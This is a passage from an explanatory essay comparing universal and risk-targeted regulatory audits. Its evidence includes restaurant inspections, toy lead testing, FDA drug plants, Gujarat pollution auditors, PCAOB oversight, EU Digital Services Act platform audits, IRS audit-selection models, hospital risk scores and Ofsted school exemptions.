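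Restaurant inspections are a better way to measure the effect of such warnings. The health district around Las Vegas inspects every licensed food business at least once a year without announcing the visit. Many restaurants there share a casino, hotel or shopping mall, and an inspector often visits several in one trip. The first restaurant has almost no warning, but staff at the others may hear that an inspector is in the building.

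In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, Makofske (2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first on an inspector's trip with its results when it was inspected later. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21 percent more demerits and found 31 percent more critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. The difference cannot be due to inspectors starting with the dirtiest kitchens, because each restaurant is compared with itself. Makofske also tested whether inspectors grow tired during a trip and found this unlikely to explain the result.

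The difference was concentrated in violations that staff can correct quickly. A kitchen can throw out spoiled food while the inspector is next door, but it cannot replace a broken drain in that time. The benefit of universal inspection therefore depends partly on whether quick corrections last. If they do, as a guard on a saw usually does, a single visit can make a workplace safer for years. If staff can lapse again the next morning, a predictable visit may bring little lasting improvement.

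Inspecting several restaurants in one trip saves travel time, which matters to an agency that has to reach every business each year, but it can alert the restaurants visited later. Makofske suggests sending a team of inspectors to start in several restaurants at once. He also warns that targeted inspection can pick the wrong restaurants. An agency that inspects restaurants with poor results more often may end up pursuing those that had no warning, while worse offenders that saw the inspector coming keep their good records.

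A study of a rule change during the pandemic found a larger effect. In May 2020 Maricopa County, Arizona, began using prearranged video calls to inspect food businesses that serve vulnerable people, such as hospitals and nursing homes. Most other food businesses still received ordinary visits. Inspectors can miss things on camera that they would see in person, so *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) looked separately at five violations that inspectors detect with the same tests in either format.

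The video inspections detected 53 percent fewer of these violations than before, relative to ordinary inspections over the same period. The decrease disappeared once inspectors returned in person. Across all types of violation, the video inspections found 41 percent fewer, but the first in-person visits afterwards found 28 percent more than before the pandemic. During the period of video inspections, kitchens could still be inspected but not by surprise. That increase suggests that they had become less careful between inspections as well as better prepared for them.

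These results concern warnings of hours or days, which US mine law forbids. Even without a warning, firms can partly predict when inspectors will come if the law sets a minimum frequency. If inspectors have to come once each quarter and have not arrived by the middle of March, a firm can expect them within two weeks. If they came in January, it can probably relax until April. Extra visits at random would remove this lull, but they would cost more than making only the visits the law requires.

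### Testing every children's product

Surprise matters less when the law requires a test of the product itself. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many because of lead paint. The following year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which tightened the limits on lead and required makers and importers to have an outside laboratory test children's products before sale. The testing requirement applied even to companies that had never had a recall.

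Lead is well suited to a universal testing rule because it harms children permanently, parents cannot see it, and a laboratory can measure it accurately against a numerical limit. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the law, counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year and 34 in 2011. The testing rule explains only part of that drop, because new lead limits, closer checks at ports and pressure from large retailers came at about the same time. The commission also postponed much of the testing requirement during those years.

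It did so largely because small makers could not afford the testing. A laboratory charges about the same to test a toy whether the company plans to sell fifty or fifty thousand. A $500 test would add one cent to the cost of each toy in a run of 50,000 and $10 to each toy in a run of 50. People who sewed baby clothes or carved wooden toys at home faced separate tests for products that differed only in a button or a coat of paint. Libraries worried about children's books, even though ordinary printed books contain very little lead.

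The act allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if the commission was satisfied that the company could not influence the results. In 2009 the commission accepted several laboratories owned by Mattel, whose recalls had helped to prompt the law, while a woodworker with a clean record had to pay an outside laboratory.

In August 2011, Congress passed a law that eased the testing rules. Makers with no more than $1 million in annual sales can now skip some outside tests for products they make in quantities of up to 7,500 a year. Their products must still meet the safety limits, and outside tests are still required where the hazard is serious, as with lead paint, cribs and pacifiers. The law also exempted ordinary books from lead testing. Congress thus kept the universal rule where a missed violation could do the most harm and relaxed it where the risk was low and testing made up a large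 part of the price.

### Drug plants move to a risk-based schedule

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a different problem, because its universal rule left out foreign plants. Until 2012, US law required the agency to inspect every domestic drug plant at least once every two years but set no minimum for foreign plants, although these made a large and growing share of the medicines and ingredients Americans used. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office estimated that at its current pace the FDA would inspect each domestic plant about every two and a half years and each foreign plant about every nine.

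The two-year rule required the FDA to keep inspecting well-run plants in New Jersey while it had never inspected some plants in India and China. In 2012 Congress replaced the rule with a risk-based schedule for both domestic and foreign plants. The FDA now ranks plants by factors such as their record of violations and recalls, the danger of the drugs they make and the time since their last inspection.

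GAO's later reports show that coverage abroad improved at first. By 2015 the FDA was inspecting more foreign plants than domestic ones. In 2016 GAO found that the FDA might never have inspected about a third of foreign plants, down from almost two-thirds in 2010. These plants show a weakness of selecting by risk, since the FDA had little information about their risk until somebody visited.

Foreign inspections declined after 2016, and the pandemic stopped most of them for a time. In 2024 GAO reported that the FDA had made 36 percent fewer drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, partly because it was losing experienced investigators. The old rule at least made a shortage of inspectors visible, because anyone could count the overdue domestic plants. Under a risk-based schedule, the agency can inspect fewer plants without missing a fixed deadline.

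The FDA also gave most foreign plants notice of its visits, sometimes up to 12 weeks, while it usually arrived at domestic plants unannounced. It had practical reasons, such as arranging visas and making sure the plant was operating. But a few hours' notice was enough to improve results in Las Vegas restaurants, so the FDA's record probably makes foreign plants look safer than they are, and a risk score based on that record would have the same bias. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad.

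## Universal audits carried out by private auditors

A government that cannot pay for enough inspectors can make every firm hire its own auditor. Most universal audit laws work this way. Listed companies pay accountants to check their accounts, Gujarat's dirtier factories pay engineers to measure their pollution, and the largest online platforms in the European Union pay for a yearly audit of how well they follow EU law. The number of audits no longer depends on the government's budget, but the firm becomes its auditor's customer.

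### From a violation to a penalty

A private audit leads to a penalty only if the auditor finds the violation and reports it, and a regulator acts on the report. In the earlier example, the regulator's full audits of all 100 firms found 80 percent of violations and made the expected penalty $8 million. Suppose private auditors are just as skilled, but report only half of the violations they find because they want to keep their clients, and the regulator acts on only half of those reports. Only 20 percent of violations then lead to a penalty, and the expected penalty falls to $2 million, which is less than the $3.2 million when the regulator audited 40 firms at random.

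Letting firms choose their auditors can make this worse, because a violator will look for a lenient one. If nine auditors in ten report everything they find and the tenth reports nothing, a violator that can identify the tenth can hire that one and avoid being reported. If the regulator assigned auditors at random, the violator would have a 90 percent chance of getting an honest one.

An auditor paid by the client may lose next year's fee by writing an unfavorable report, and can offer a lower price by skipping tests. Even an honest auditor can miss violations if the firm decides which files to hand over. If this halves the share of violations the auditor finds, the expected penalty in the example drops to $1 million.

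An audit's effect also depends on who reads the report and who checks the auditor. A report that goes only to a regulator has no effect if officials file it unread, but a published report can also reach investors, customers and journalists. An auditor who lies risks being caught if someone else repeats a sample of the tests.

### Gujarat's environmental auditors

The High Court of Gujarat introduced private pollution audits in 1996 because state inspections seemed to be failing. Plants in certain polluting industries had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent readings to the plant and the state pollution board. The scheme had formal safeguards. The board recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

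Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of plant. Some auditors reportedly charged as little as 10,000 rupees for a report. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

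Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reformed system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a random half of the plants, they made four changes:

- The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
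- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

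| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while repeated readings found that 59 percent did. Most of the false reports placed the plant just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than an implausibly low reading. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though the table shows that some auditors were still misreporting.

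Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. Because they used the same staff and equipment in both, the improvement came from the change in their incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, from 57 to about 60 percent, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the board's harshest penalties, so they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The size of the average reduction is somewhat uncertain, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard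 deviations if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

This is strong evidence that the auditor's incentives affect detection, and that better detection can change what firms do. Extra government inspections in the same state achieved much less, possibly because only the plants in the audit experiment received a letter explaining the new system.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but no control group received the other three changes without it. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeated readings, for example, would leave auditors free to keep the extra money without doing more accurate work.

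Better auditors also did not make the audits universal. Each year about three in ten plants filed no report, even though they could be shut down for not filing. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but the non-filers also seem to have included especially dirty plants. A regulator that wants to audit a whole class therefore has to pursue the firms that do not file.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but their assumptions about the harm from pollution may not fit Gujarat. In 2015 the board issued guidelines requiring random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, an announcement by J-PAL, the four economists' research network. The board has long missed its own inspection targets, which is a reason to check whether it follows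 the new rules.

### Inspecting the accountants

US companies still choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, but a public body now checks the accountants' work. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, in 2002. The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, inspects the audit firms and can fine them. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

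Each year, the PCAOB inspects every audit firm with at least 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms less often. Only six firms are large enough for yearly inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Inspectors review only some of each firm's audits, so any single audit may go unreviewed.

Listed companies need an audit whether or not anyone inspects their auditor. Research on the PCAOB can therefore show how inspecting auditors affects audit quality when the probability of an audit stays at 100 percent.

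Some foreign governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors, even those with clients listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection did better on measures such as warning that a client might not survive and reporting weaknesses in its internal controls. Countries that bar foreign inspectors probably differ in other ways, but Lamoreaux found the same pattern in places with and without their own audit regulator.

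DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits*, studied how auditors respond to criticism from inspectors. Auditors of many listed companies check the accounts and also give an opinion on the company's internal controls, such as whether two people must approve a large payment. When inspectors found more deficiencies in an audit firm's work on these controls, the firm went on to give more clients adverse opinions. A working paper by DeFond and Lennox (2015) reports that the additional adverse opinions went to clients that deserved them, so the auditors do not appear to have issued them just to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose.

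Investors also seem to trust the accounts more. The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, and Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used these differences in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* to study its effect. They found that investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was under PCAOB oversight. This shows that investors found the figures more credible, but does not show that the figures became more accurate.

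The benefits may extend to audits that the PCAOB doesn't inspect. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that a foreign audit firm's first inspection improved its work for clients with no US listing. The improvement exceeded any effect of the threat of inspection, so auditors apparently learned from the inspection itself. *The unintended consequences of the frequency of PCAOB inspection* (2016) links yearly inspection of small and midsize audit firms to more rigorous decisions than inspection every three years.

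Auditors can prepare for an inspector, just as restaurants can. Accounting firms also inspect their own teams, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that the teams can often predict which audits the firm will check and put more work into them. They return to their earlier level of effort after a favourable rating, but work harder on the client's later audits after an unfavourable one. A check on auditors is likely to work better if they can't tell which files it will cover.

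The PCAOB studies provide less direct evidence than the Gujarat experiment. None assigned inspections at random, and most measure auditors' opinions or investors' reactions rather than frauds prevented. Still, their different comparisons all suggest that inspecting auditors improved audits, even though companies continued to hire and pay the auditors. This approach depends on inspectors staying tough, and the CLS Blue Sky Blog article raises the question of whether the SEC or a newly appointed board is trying to soften the findings on the largest firms.

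### Audits of very large online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a yearly audit of every platform and search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have now crossed it.

The audit proceeds in several steps:

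1. The platform hires and pays an independent auditor with expertise in risk management and the technical competence to examine algorithms.
2. The platform gives the auditor access to all relevant data, along with any benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
3. The auditor sets criteria for each legal duty and tests whether the platform meets them.
4. It gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes wherever the overall opinion is not positive.
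5. The platform publishes the audit report, with a second report on what it has done about the recommendations.

On paper, auditors have good access and the public can read the results. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, and the DSA did not create a counterpart to the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work.

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the overall opinion was negative for 18 of 19 platforms in 2024, all but Wikipedia, and for 19 of the 23 platforms in scope in 2025. A platform can fail overall because of a few duties. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) counted conclusions on individual duties and found that the negative share fell from 11 to 6 percent between the two rounds, while the positive share rose from 72 to 79 percent.

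Platforms may have become more compliant, but KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, and the figures apparently leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion, since the three kinds of conclusion add up to 100 percent. If auditors stop judging the most disputed duties, the remaining results will look better.

Auditors have declined to judge compliance with many DSA duties. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in Facebook's first audit because the Commission was investigating Facebook. EY reasoned that the investigators might hold evidence it had not seen. Holznagel replies that the DSA does not allow auditors to skip a duty on these grounds, and that they should look hardest where the Commission already suspects a violation. The Commission is examining those duties anyway, which limits the harm to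 detection. But an investigation can last for years, and a second set of findings could help to finish it sooner.

### Auditing without a benchmark

The DSA requires platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", for example to public health and civic debate, but does not define how much reduction is enough. An auditor judging whether a video platform has done enough about the spread of false medical advice has no numerical limit to test against, unlike a laboratory testing toys for lead.

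According to Holznagel, EY used the text of the law as its criterion for Facebook's vague duties and added the company's own definition where there was one. For example, Facebook had to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, which it defined as at least seven violations in a year. EY's contract with Facebook stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. An auditor who accepts Facebook's definition checks whether the company follows its own rule, even if the law requires a stricter one.

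Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves. This would make audits more subjective, and one auditor could pass conduct that another fails, but he thinks the variety of views is useful while the law is new. The auditors' caution is understandable, since platforms could challenge any standard an accountant made up. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil society groups Liberties and EPD instead call on the Commission to clarify what it expects of audit methods and on the board of national regulators to set clearer benchmarks.

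Child safety offers some evidence that official guidance helps. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most platforms now compare their practices with them, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). An auditor can check whether a platform follows a guideline much more easily than whether it has reduced a risk.

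Where duties remained vague, most auditors checked procedures. They checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a remedy, but rarely whether it had overlooked a risk. For YouTube, EY confirmed that the main factors in the recommendation code matched the public description, but expressed no opinion on the algorithms' design or operation.

X, formerly Twitter, had a tougher auditor in the first round, FTI Consulting. FTI gave conclusions on duties under investigation and was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on managing systemic risk (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*). X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on the duties under investigation, saying that the Commission might reach a different view. For the next round it hired BDO, which withheld conclusions on such duties, as an industry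 group it belongs to advises auditors to do.

The sequence is what the auditor-pays problem predicts, and of the 19 platforms that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress switched auditors. But a company can have good reasons to change auditors, and X may simply have been less compliant than other platforms. Pornhub is a partial counterexample, because it kept FTI as its auditor after FTI found that it was failing to protect minors. FTI reached the same finding the next year, but Pornhub still refuses to introduce site-wide age checks, so a critical audit does not always change a platform's conduct.

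### What the Commission did with the audits

The Commission's rules for the audits give auditors "a special role" in assessing compliance "early on", but the Commission opened its investigation into X in December 2023, before the first audit reports came out. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties. Albert says such decisions rest on the Commission's own findings, though audits can add to the factual background.

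*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities read through the first round of reports to identify the most common risks across the EU. The audits have therefore helped regulators understand the platforms, but there is little public evidence that they have led to penalties. A year after X rejected its auditor's recommendations on systemic risk, the Commission had still not resolved its investigation of X's duties in that area.

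### Reputation and liability

Defenders of private auditing argue that auditors have a strong reason to be honest, because an auditor caught lying would lose clients and could face lawsuits. This argument is most convincing where someone outside the audited firm relies on the report. Investors, for example, may pay more for shares in a company with a respected auditor, so the company has a reason to hire one. A factory in Gujarat has much less to gain from an auditor known for honesty, although Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even there.

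They also expect reputation to work better in a market with a few large auditors, each with a valuable name to protect, but they doubt that this is enough without oversight. Evidence from the accounting market supports their doubts. Lennox and Pittman compared 483 PCAOB inspection reports with changes in audit firms' market shares and found that firms did not lose business after bad reports, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Clients may have trusted the firms to improve, or may have learned little from the reports. Earlier research cited by Defond and Lennox found that clients are more likely to dismiss an auditor that gives them an adverse opinion, so an auditor can lose more business by reporting a problem than by missing one.

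Liability also has mixed effects. Albert suspects that DSA auditors decline to judge duties under investigation really because they fear that the Commission will contradict them and that they will then be sued. An auditor is liable mainly for wrong opinions, so giving no opinion is often safest. In Gujarat, auditors already risked losing their certificates, but the threat had little effect while nobody repeated their measurements.

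Repeating a sample of the auditor's work is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Random assignment is harder for complex companies, because a new auditor may need months to learn how the business works. For these companies, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year, which would spread the learning time over a longer period while still preventing the company from dismissing an auditor over a bad report.

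## How targeting fails, and systems that combine both approaches

Universal audits are expensive whether the government or the firm pays, so most agencies still select many of the firms they audit. If an agency has a poor signal of which firms are breaking the rules, it leaves most of the class unaudited and still spends much of its time on compliant firms.

### A tax model that barely told risky returns from safe ones

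The IRS picks many of the corporate tax returns it audits with a computer model called the Discriminant Analysis System, which scores the returns of corporations with at least $10 million in assets. The agency then sorts the returns into six bands, the first of which holds the 10 percent it considers riskiest. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, analysed 10,755 of these audits that closed in the 2015 to 2018 fiscal years and found that 47 percent ended with no change to the return. The 10,755 included some returns for years that auditors had added to a case themselves. Among the 7,831 that the system had selected as the primary return, the no-change rate was 55 percent.

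In a universal audit, a no-change rate of 47 percent could be good news, because it might mean that nearly half of the firms were complying. Nobody had predicted that those firms were breaking the rules. But a scoring model exists to steer auditors away from compliant companies, so the no-change rate should be much lower in the riskiest band than in the safest. The model achieved this to some extent for companies with more than $100 million in assets, but not for smaller ones, which made up more than half of the audits:

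| Company's assets | Returns audited | No change, riskiest band | No change, safest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m to $50m | 3,479 | 47% | 41% |
| $50m to $100m | 2,382 | 53% | 52% |
| $100m to $250m | 2,249 | 47% | 60% |
| $250m to $500m | 1,106 | 37% | 55% |
| $500m to $1bn | 720 | 30% | 41% |
| $1bn to $5bn | 664 | 20% | 40% |
| All sizes, including 155 returns above $5bn | 10,755 | 44% | 49% |

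Overall, 100 audits in the riskiest band would have changed 56 returns, and 100 in the safest band would have changed 51. The model ranked companies with more than $1 billion in assets fairly well, and these companies accounted for 93 percent of the extra tax the IRS's large-business division recommended from corporate audits in 2018. Among the smallest companies, the returns rated riskiest were more likely to need no change than those rated safest.

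The comparison may slightly understate how well the model works. If staff screened the low-scoring returns by other means before opening an audit, the ones they audited would look riskier than the band as a whole. A no-change result also doesn't prove that a company complied. When the IRS surveyed its employees about the problem, they blamed poor case selection and a flawed risk assessment, but also said they had too little time to work cases properly.

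TIGTA estimated that the IRS spent $22.7 million on excess hours. The IRS treats 200 hours as the upper end of an average audit, and 2,211 of the no-change audits exceeded that by a total of 335,949 hours, which TIGTA multiplied by an average staff cost of $67.64 an hour. The first 200 hours of the same audits cost about another $30 million at that rate, and neither figure includes what the companies spent. The IRS said that some long audits ended without a change because the law or its own legal position had shifted, so not all of this was avoidable.

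The no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing to correct, rose from 32 percent for returns scored before June 2013 to 53 percent for those scored from 2016. Audits that find nothing tend to close sooner, which inflates the later figure. The IRS had designed the version of the model used from 2016 mainly to raise more tax per audit, and only secondarily to reduce the no-change rate, but the riskiest bands did not consistently bring in the most money. The IRS agreed that the rates showed a serious problem and released a new model in April 2020, which TIGTA did not review.

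### Hospital risk scores

TIGTA could compare only returns that the IRS had chosen to audit. English hospitals offer a better test because their regulator, the Care Quality Commission, gave a risk score to every hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals) and then set out to inspect every trust, whatever its score.

The score combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, complaints from whistleblowers and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The commission added these up and divided by the worst possible total. A trust with 100 relevant indicators, six at "risk" and one at "elevated risk", would score 8 out of 200, or 4 percent, and fall in the fourth of six bands.

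Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, matched these scores to the results of the next 103 inspections. Inspectors gave a rating below "good" to 39 of the 50 trusts in the three riskier bands and to 43 of the 53 in the three safer ones. Treated as predictions of whether a trust would be rated below "good", the scores were right 47.6 percent of the time. Predicting a rating below "good" for every trust would have been right 80 percent of the time.

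The scores did slightly better at finding the worst trusts. Of the 27 in the riskiest band, 6 were found "inadequate", the lowest rating, compared with 7 of the other 76. But this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and a regulator that inspected only the riskiest band would have missed 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts. The commission may also have brought forward inspections of low-scoring trusts that it had other reasons to worry about, which would make the scores look less accurate than they were.

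Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, tried to get more out of the same data by using a statistical model to weight each indicator. They fitted the model to the first half of the trusts to be inspected, then used it to predict the ratings of the rest. It matched every rating in the first half but only 24 percent in the second, about what guessing would achieve. With 57 indicators to explain about 60 trusts, the model could fit the first half perfectly without capturing any pattern that held for other trusts. Machine learning methods produced nothing useful either.

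One plausible reason is that averages for a whole trust hide a bad ward. Another is that inspectors look at things the indicators don't measure. The inspectors' ratings may also be unreliable, in which case inspecting every hospital would be less informative than it seems.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that it may be better to keep inspecting every trust, or to choose trusts at random, even if visits become rarer. Targeting helps little when four in five trusts need attention. The commission had limited freedom to follow this advice because, according to *Wisdom of patients*, the law requires it to choose inspections by risk.

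### Schools that inspectors stopped visiting

In 2012 the British government exempted primary and secondary schools in England from routine inspection if their last rating was "outstanding", the highest of four. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, could still inspect an exempt school if complaints or exam results raised concerns, or if the school changed significantly. It inspected 11 percent of the exempt schools in the 2018/19 school year. The exemption ended in November 2020.

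Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports on 371 exempt schools that had a full inspection in 2021/22, on average more than 13 years after their last. Only 17 percent kept the top rating, while 62 percent fell to "good" and 21 percent fell lower. Amanda Spielman, then chief inspector, said this showed that "removing a school from scrutiny does not make it better", as Whittaker reports in *Four in five ‘outstanding’ schools lose top Ofsted grade*.

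Ofsted had an interest in that conclusion, and its figures overstate how much harm the exemption did. It first inspected the schools that had waited longest, so the 371 schools were not typical. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports that 30 percent of exempt schools kept the rating over the three years to 2024. Inspectors had also changed what they looked for. When the exemption ended, 82 percent of the schools had not had a full inspection under either of the two most recent sets of criteria, and about a fifth had earned the top rating in a lighter type of inspection. Some schools had probably earned the top rating in an unusually good week and would have lost it on a second visit even if nothing at the school had changed.

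Inspectors' strictness varies too. Schools Week's *Twofold rise in secondaries losing outstanding rating under Ofsted clampdown* reports that 38 percent of the outstanding secondary schools inspected in 2017/18 lost the rating, compared with 75 percent of those inspected the following year. Schools are very unlikely to have worsened that fast, so either Ofsted chose different schools or the inspectors became tougher.

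After the exemption ended, the share of all outstanding schools that kept the rating at a full inspection rose from 16 percent in 2021/22 to 39 percent in 2023/24. Whittaker's *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* reports several explanations from school leaders and researchers: Ofsted was now inspecting schools that had been inspected more recently, more time had passed since the pandemic, and inspectors may have become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a head teacher's death. One trust's chief executive said that schools "learn to play the game" as each set of criteria becomes familiar.

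Ofsted's shorter inspections of outstanding schools in 2023/24 allow a fairer comparison. Inspectors doubted the rating at 38 percent of previously exempt schools and at 26 percent of those that had never been exempt. The exemption might explain part of this gap, but the never-exempt schools include nurseries and special schools, which differ in other ways.

The risk assessments were of some use. About 1,900 of the 3,900 schools rated outstanding in 2012 lost the rating during the exemption, usually after a risk assessment had prompted a visit. But Ofsted had assessed the 371 schools many times without finding enough cause to inspect them, and a fifth turned out to be below "good". Inspectors evidently notice a good deal that exam results and complaints don't reveal.

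Other evidence is more favourable to targeting. Blanc compares workplace safety in Britain, where the inspectorate emphasises risk, with Germany, where inspections have been several times more frequent. Britain has had fewer fatal accidents. He warns that he chose the countries because they had data, and that the difference may have many causes. Even so, the comparison suggests that fewer, better-chosen inspections do not always leave people less safe.

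### When firms learn the signal

A firm that knows which signals attract auditors can change those signals without changing its conduct. An employer can lower its reported injury rate by fitting guards to its saws or by discouraging workers from reporting cuts, and either makes the firm look safer to a regulator that relies on the reports. Signals that come from someone else, such as a bank's report of a customer's interest income, are harder to manipulate.

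The IRS keeps secret some details of how it selects tax returns for audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) had access to information about the selection for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, but agency policy stopped them from publishing details that taxpayers could use to manipulate their audit risk. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well the selection works. The hospital regulator instead published its indicators and every trust's score. Allen and colleagues think hospitals were unlikely to distort the figures to influence the regulator, since other parts of the health service already collected them.

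Hospitals did manage what inspectors saw in person. *Accounting for failure* quotes an informant who described "the Queen Mother approach", in which hospitals rolled out the red carpet for announced visits and sent "people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". An earlier regulator responded by adding unannounced visits.

Self-reported violations are an ambiguous signal. Helland (1998) found that firms reported more of their own violations after an inspection had caught one, and interprets this as a way of showing regulators that they are willing to cooperate. A regulator that relaxes its scrutiny in response may be rewarding real improvement or only the confession of minor violations. Few studies directly measure how often firms deceive regulators in this way, perhaps because successful deception is hard to detect.

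### What past audits cannot teach a model

Suppose a tax agency has audited retailers for years but has never audited a software company. Its records show that 30 percent of the audited retailers underpaid. Among software companies, 60 percent are underpaying, but the records contain no data on them. A model trained on these records has no basis for recommending a software company, so the agency audits more retailers and collects more evidence about retailers. The model may appear accurate because nobody checks the returns it doesn't select.

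An agency learns whether a return was accurate only if it audits the return, which Elzayn and colleagues call the selective labels problem. The IRS's corporate model has a version of this problem. At the time of the inspector general's review, the agency was building that model's replacement from 2006 and 2007 returns that its staff had already chosen to audit. The developers counted a return as compliant whenever its audit closed without a change in tax, even if the auditor had examined only one issue. They accepted the risk that such an audit had missed ten others.

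The data were also old, because large audits take so long that the IRS usually waits six or seven years for a representative set of results from a single tax year. TIGTA recommended also testing the new model on more recent returns, since business and tax law had changed, but the IRS replied that an incomplete set would add little. Both had a point, since the audits that finish early are not typical, but tests on returns from 2010 and 2011 alone cannot show whether the model detects a kind of avoidance invented in 2018.

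### Who gets picked

Selective auditing can also fall more heavily on some groups, even when the regulator does not intend it. The IRS does not collect data on race, so Elzayn and colleagues used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the chance that each taxpayer was Black. They checked their assumptions against a smaller group whose race was known. Using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, they found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

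Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, the benefit for low-income workers. At every level of underreported tax, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants.

The researchers attributed this largely to the IRS's focus on overclaimed credits in its main program for auditing these claimants. Simulations with that focus selected Black claimants more often, in part because their returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children. The largest underpayments, however, came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. When the researchers instead simulated choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax of any kind, Black claimants were selected less often than others, and the audits found more unpaid tax.

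In this case the fairer rule would also have been better at finding unpaid tax. Each audit would have cost more, though, because checking a business's income is much more expensive for the IRS than checking a claimed child by post. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) notes that the agency's models have traditionally predicted whether a taxpayer misreported rather than by how much. Such a model would rank a return with a 60 percent chance of a $500 error above one with a 30 percent chance of a $50,000 error.

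This evidence concerns people, but a similar bias could affect firms if a regulator targets violations that are easy to prove, which small firms without lawyers may commit more often. Political pressure can also distort selection. Helland found that local economic conditions influenced which firms inspectors visited, and argues that targeting gives interest groups a chance to influence enforcement.

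### Random audits that correct the model

Regulators have several ways to combine broad coverage with targeting. The simplest is to choose a small share of audits by lot and use the results to correct the model that chooses the others. The IRS does this for individual taxpayers through its National Research Program:

1. The agency draws a random sample of returns, with set numbers from different groups of taxpayers.
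2. Auditors check each return almost line by line, including returns that look harmless.
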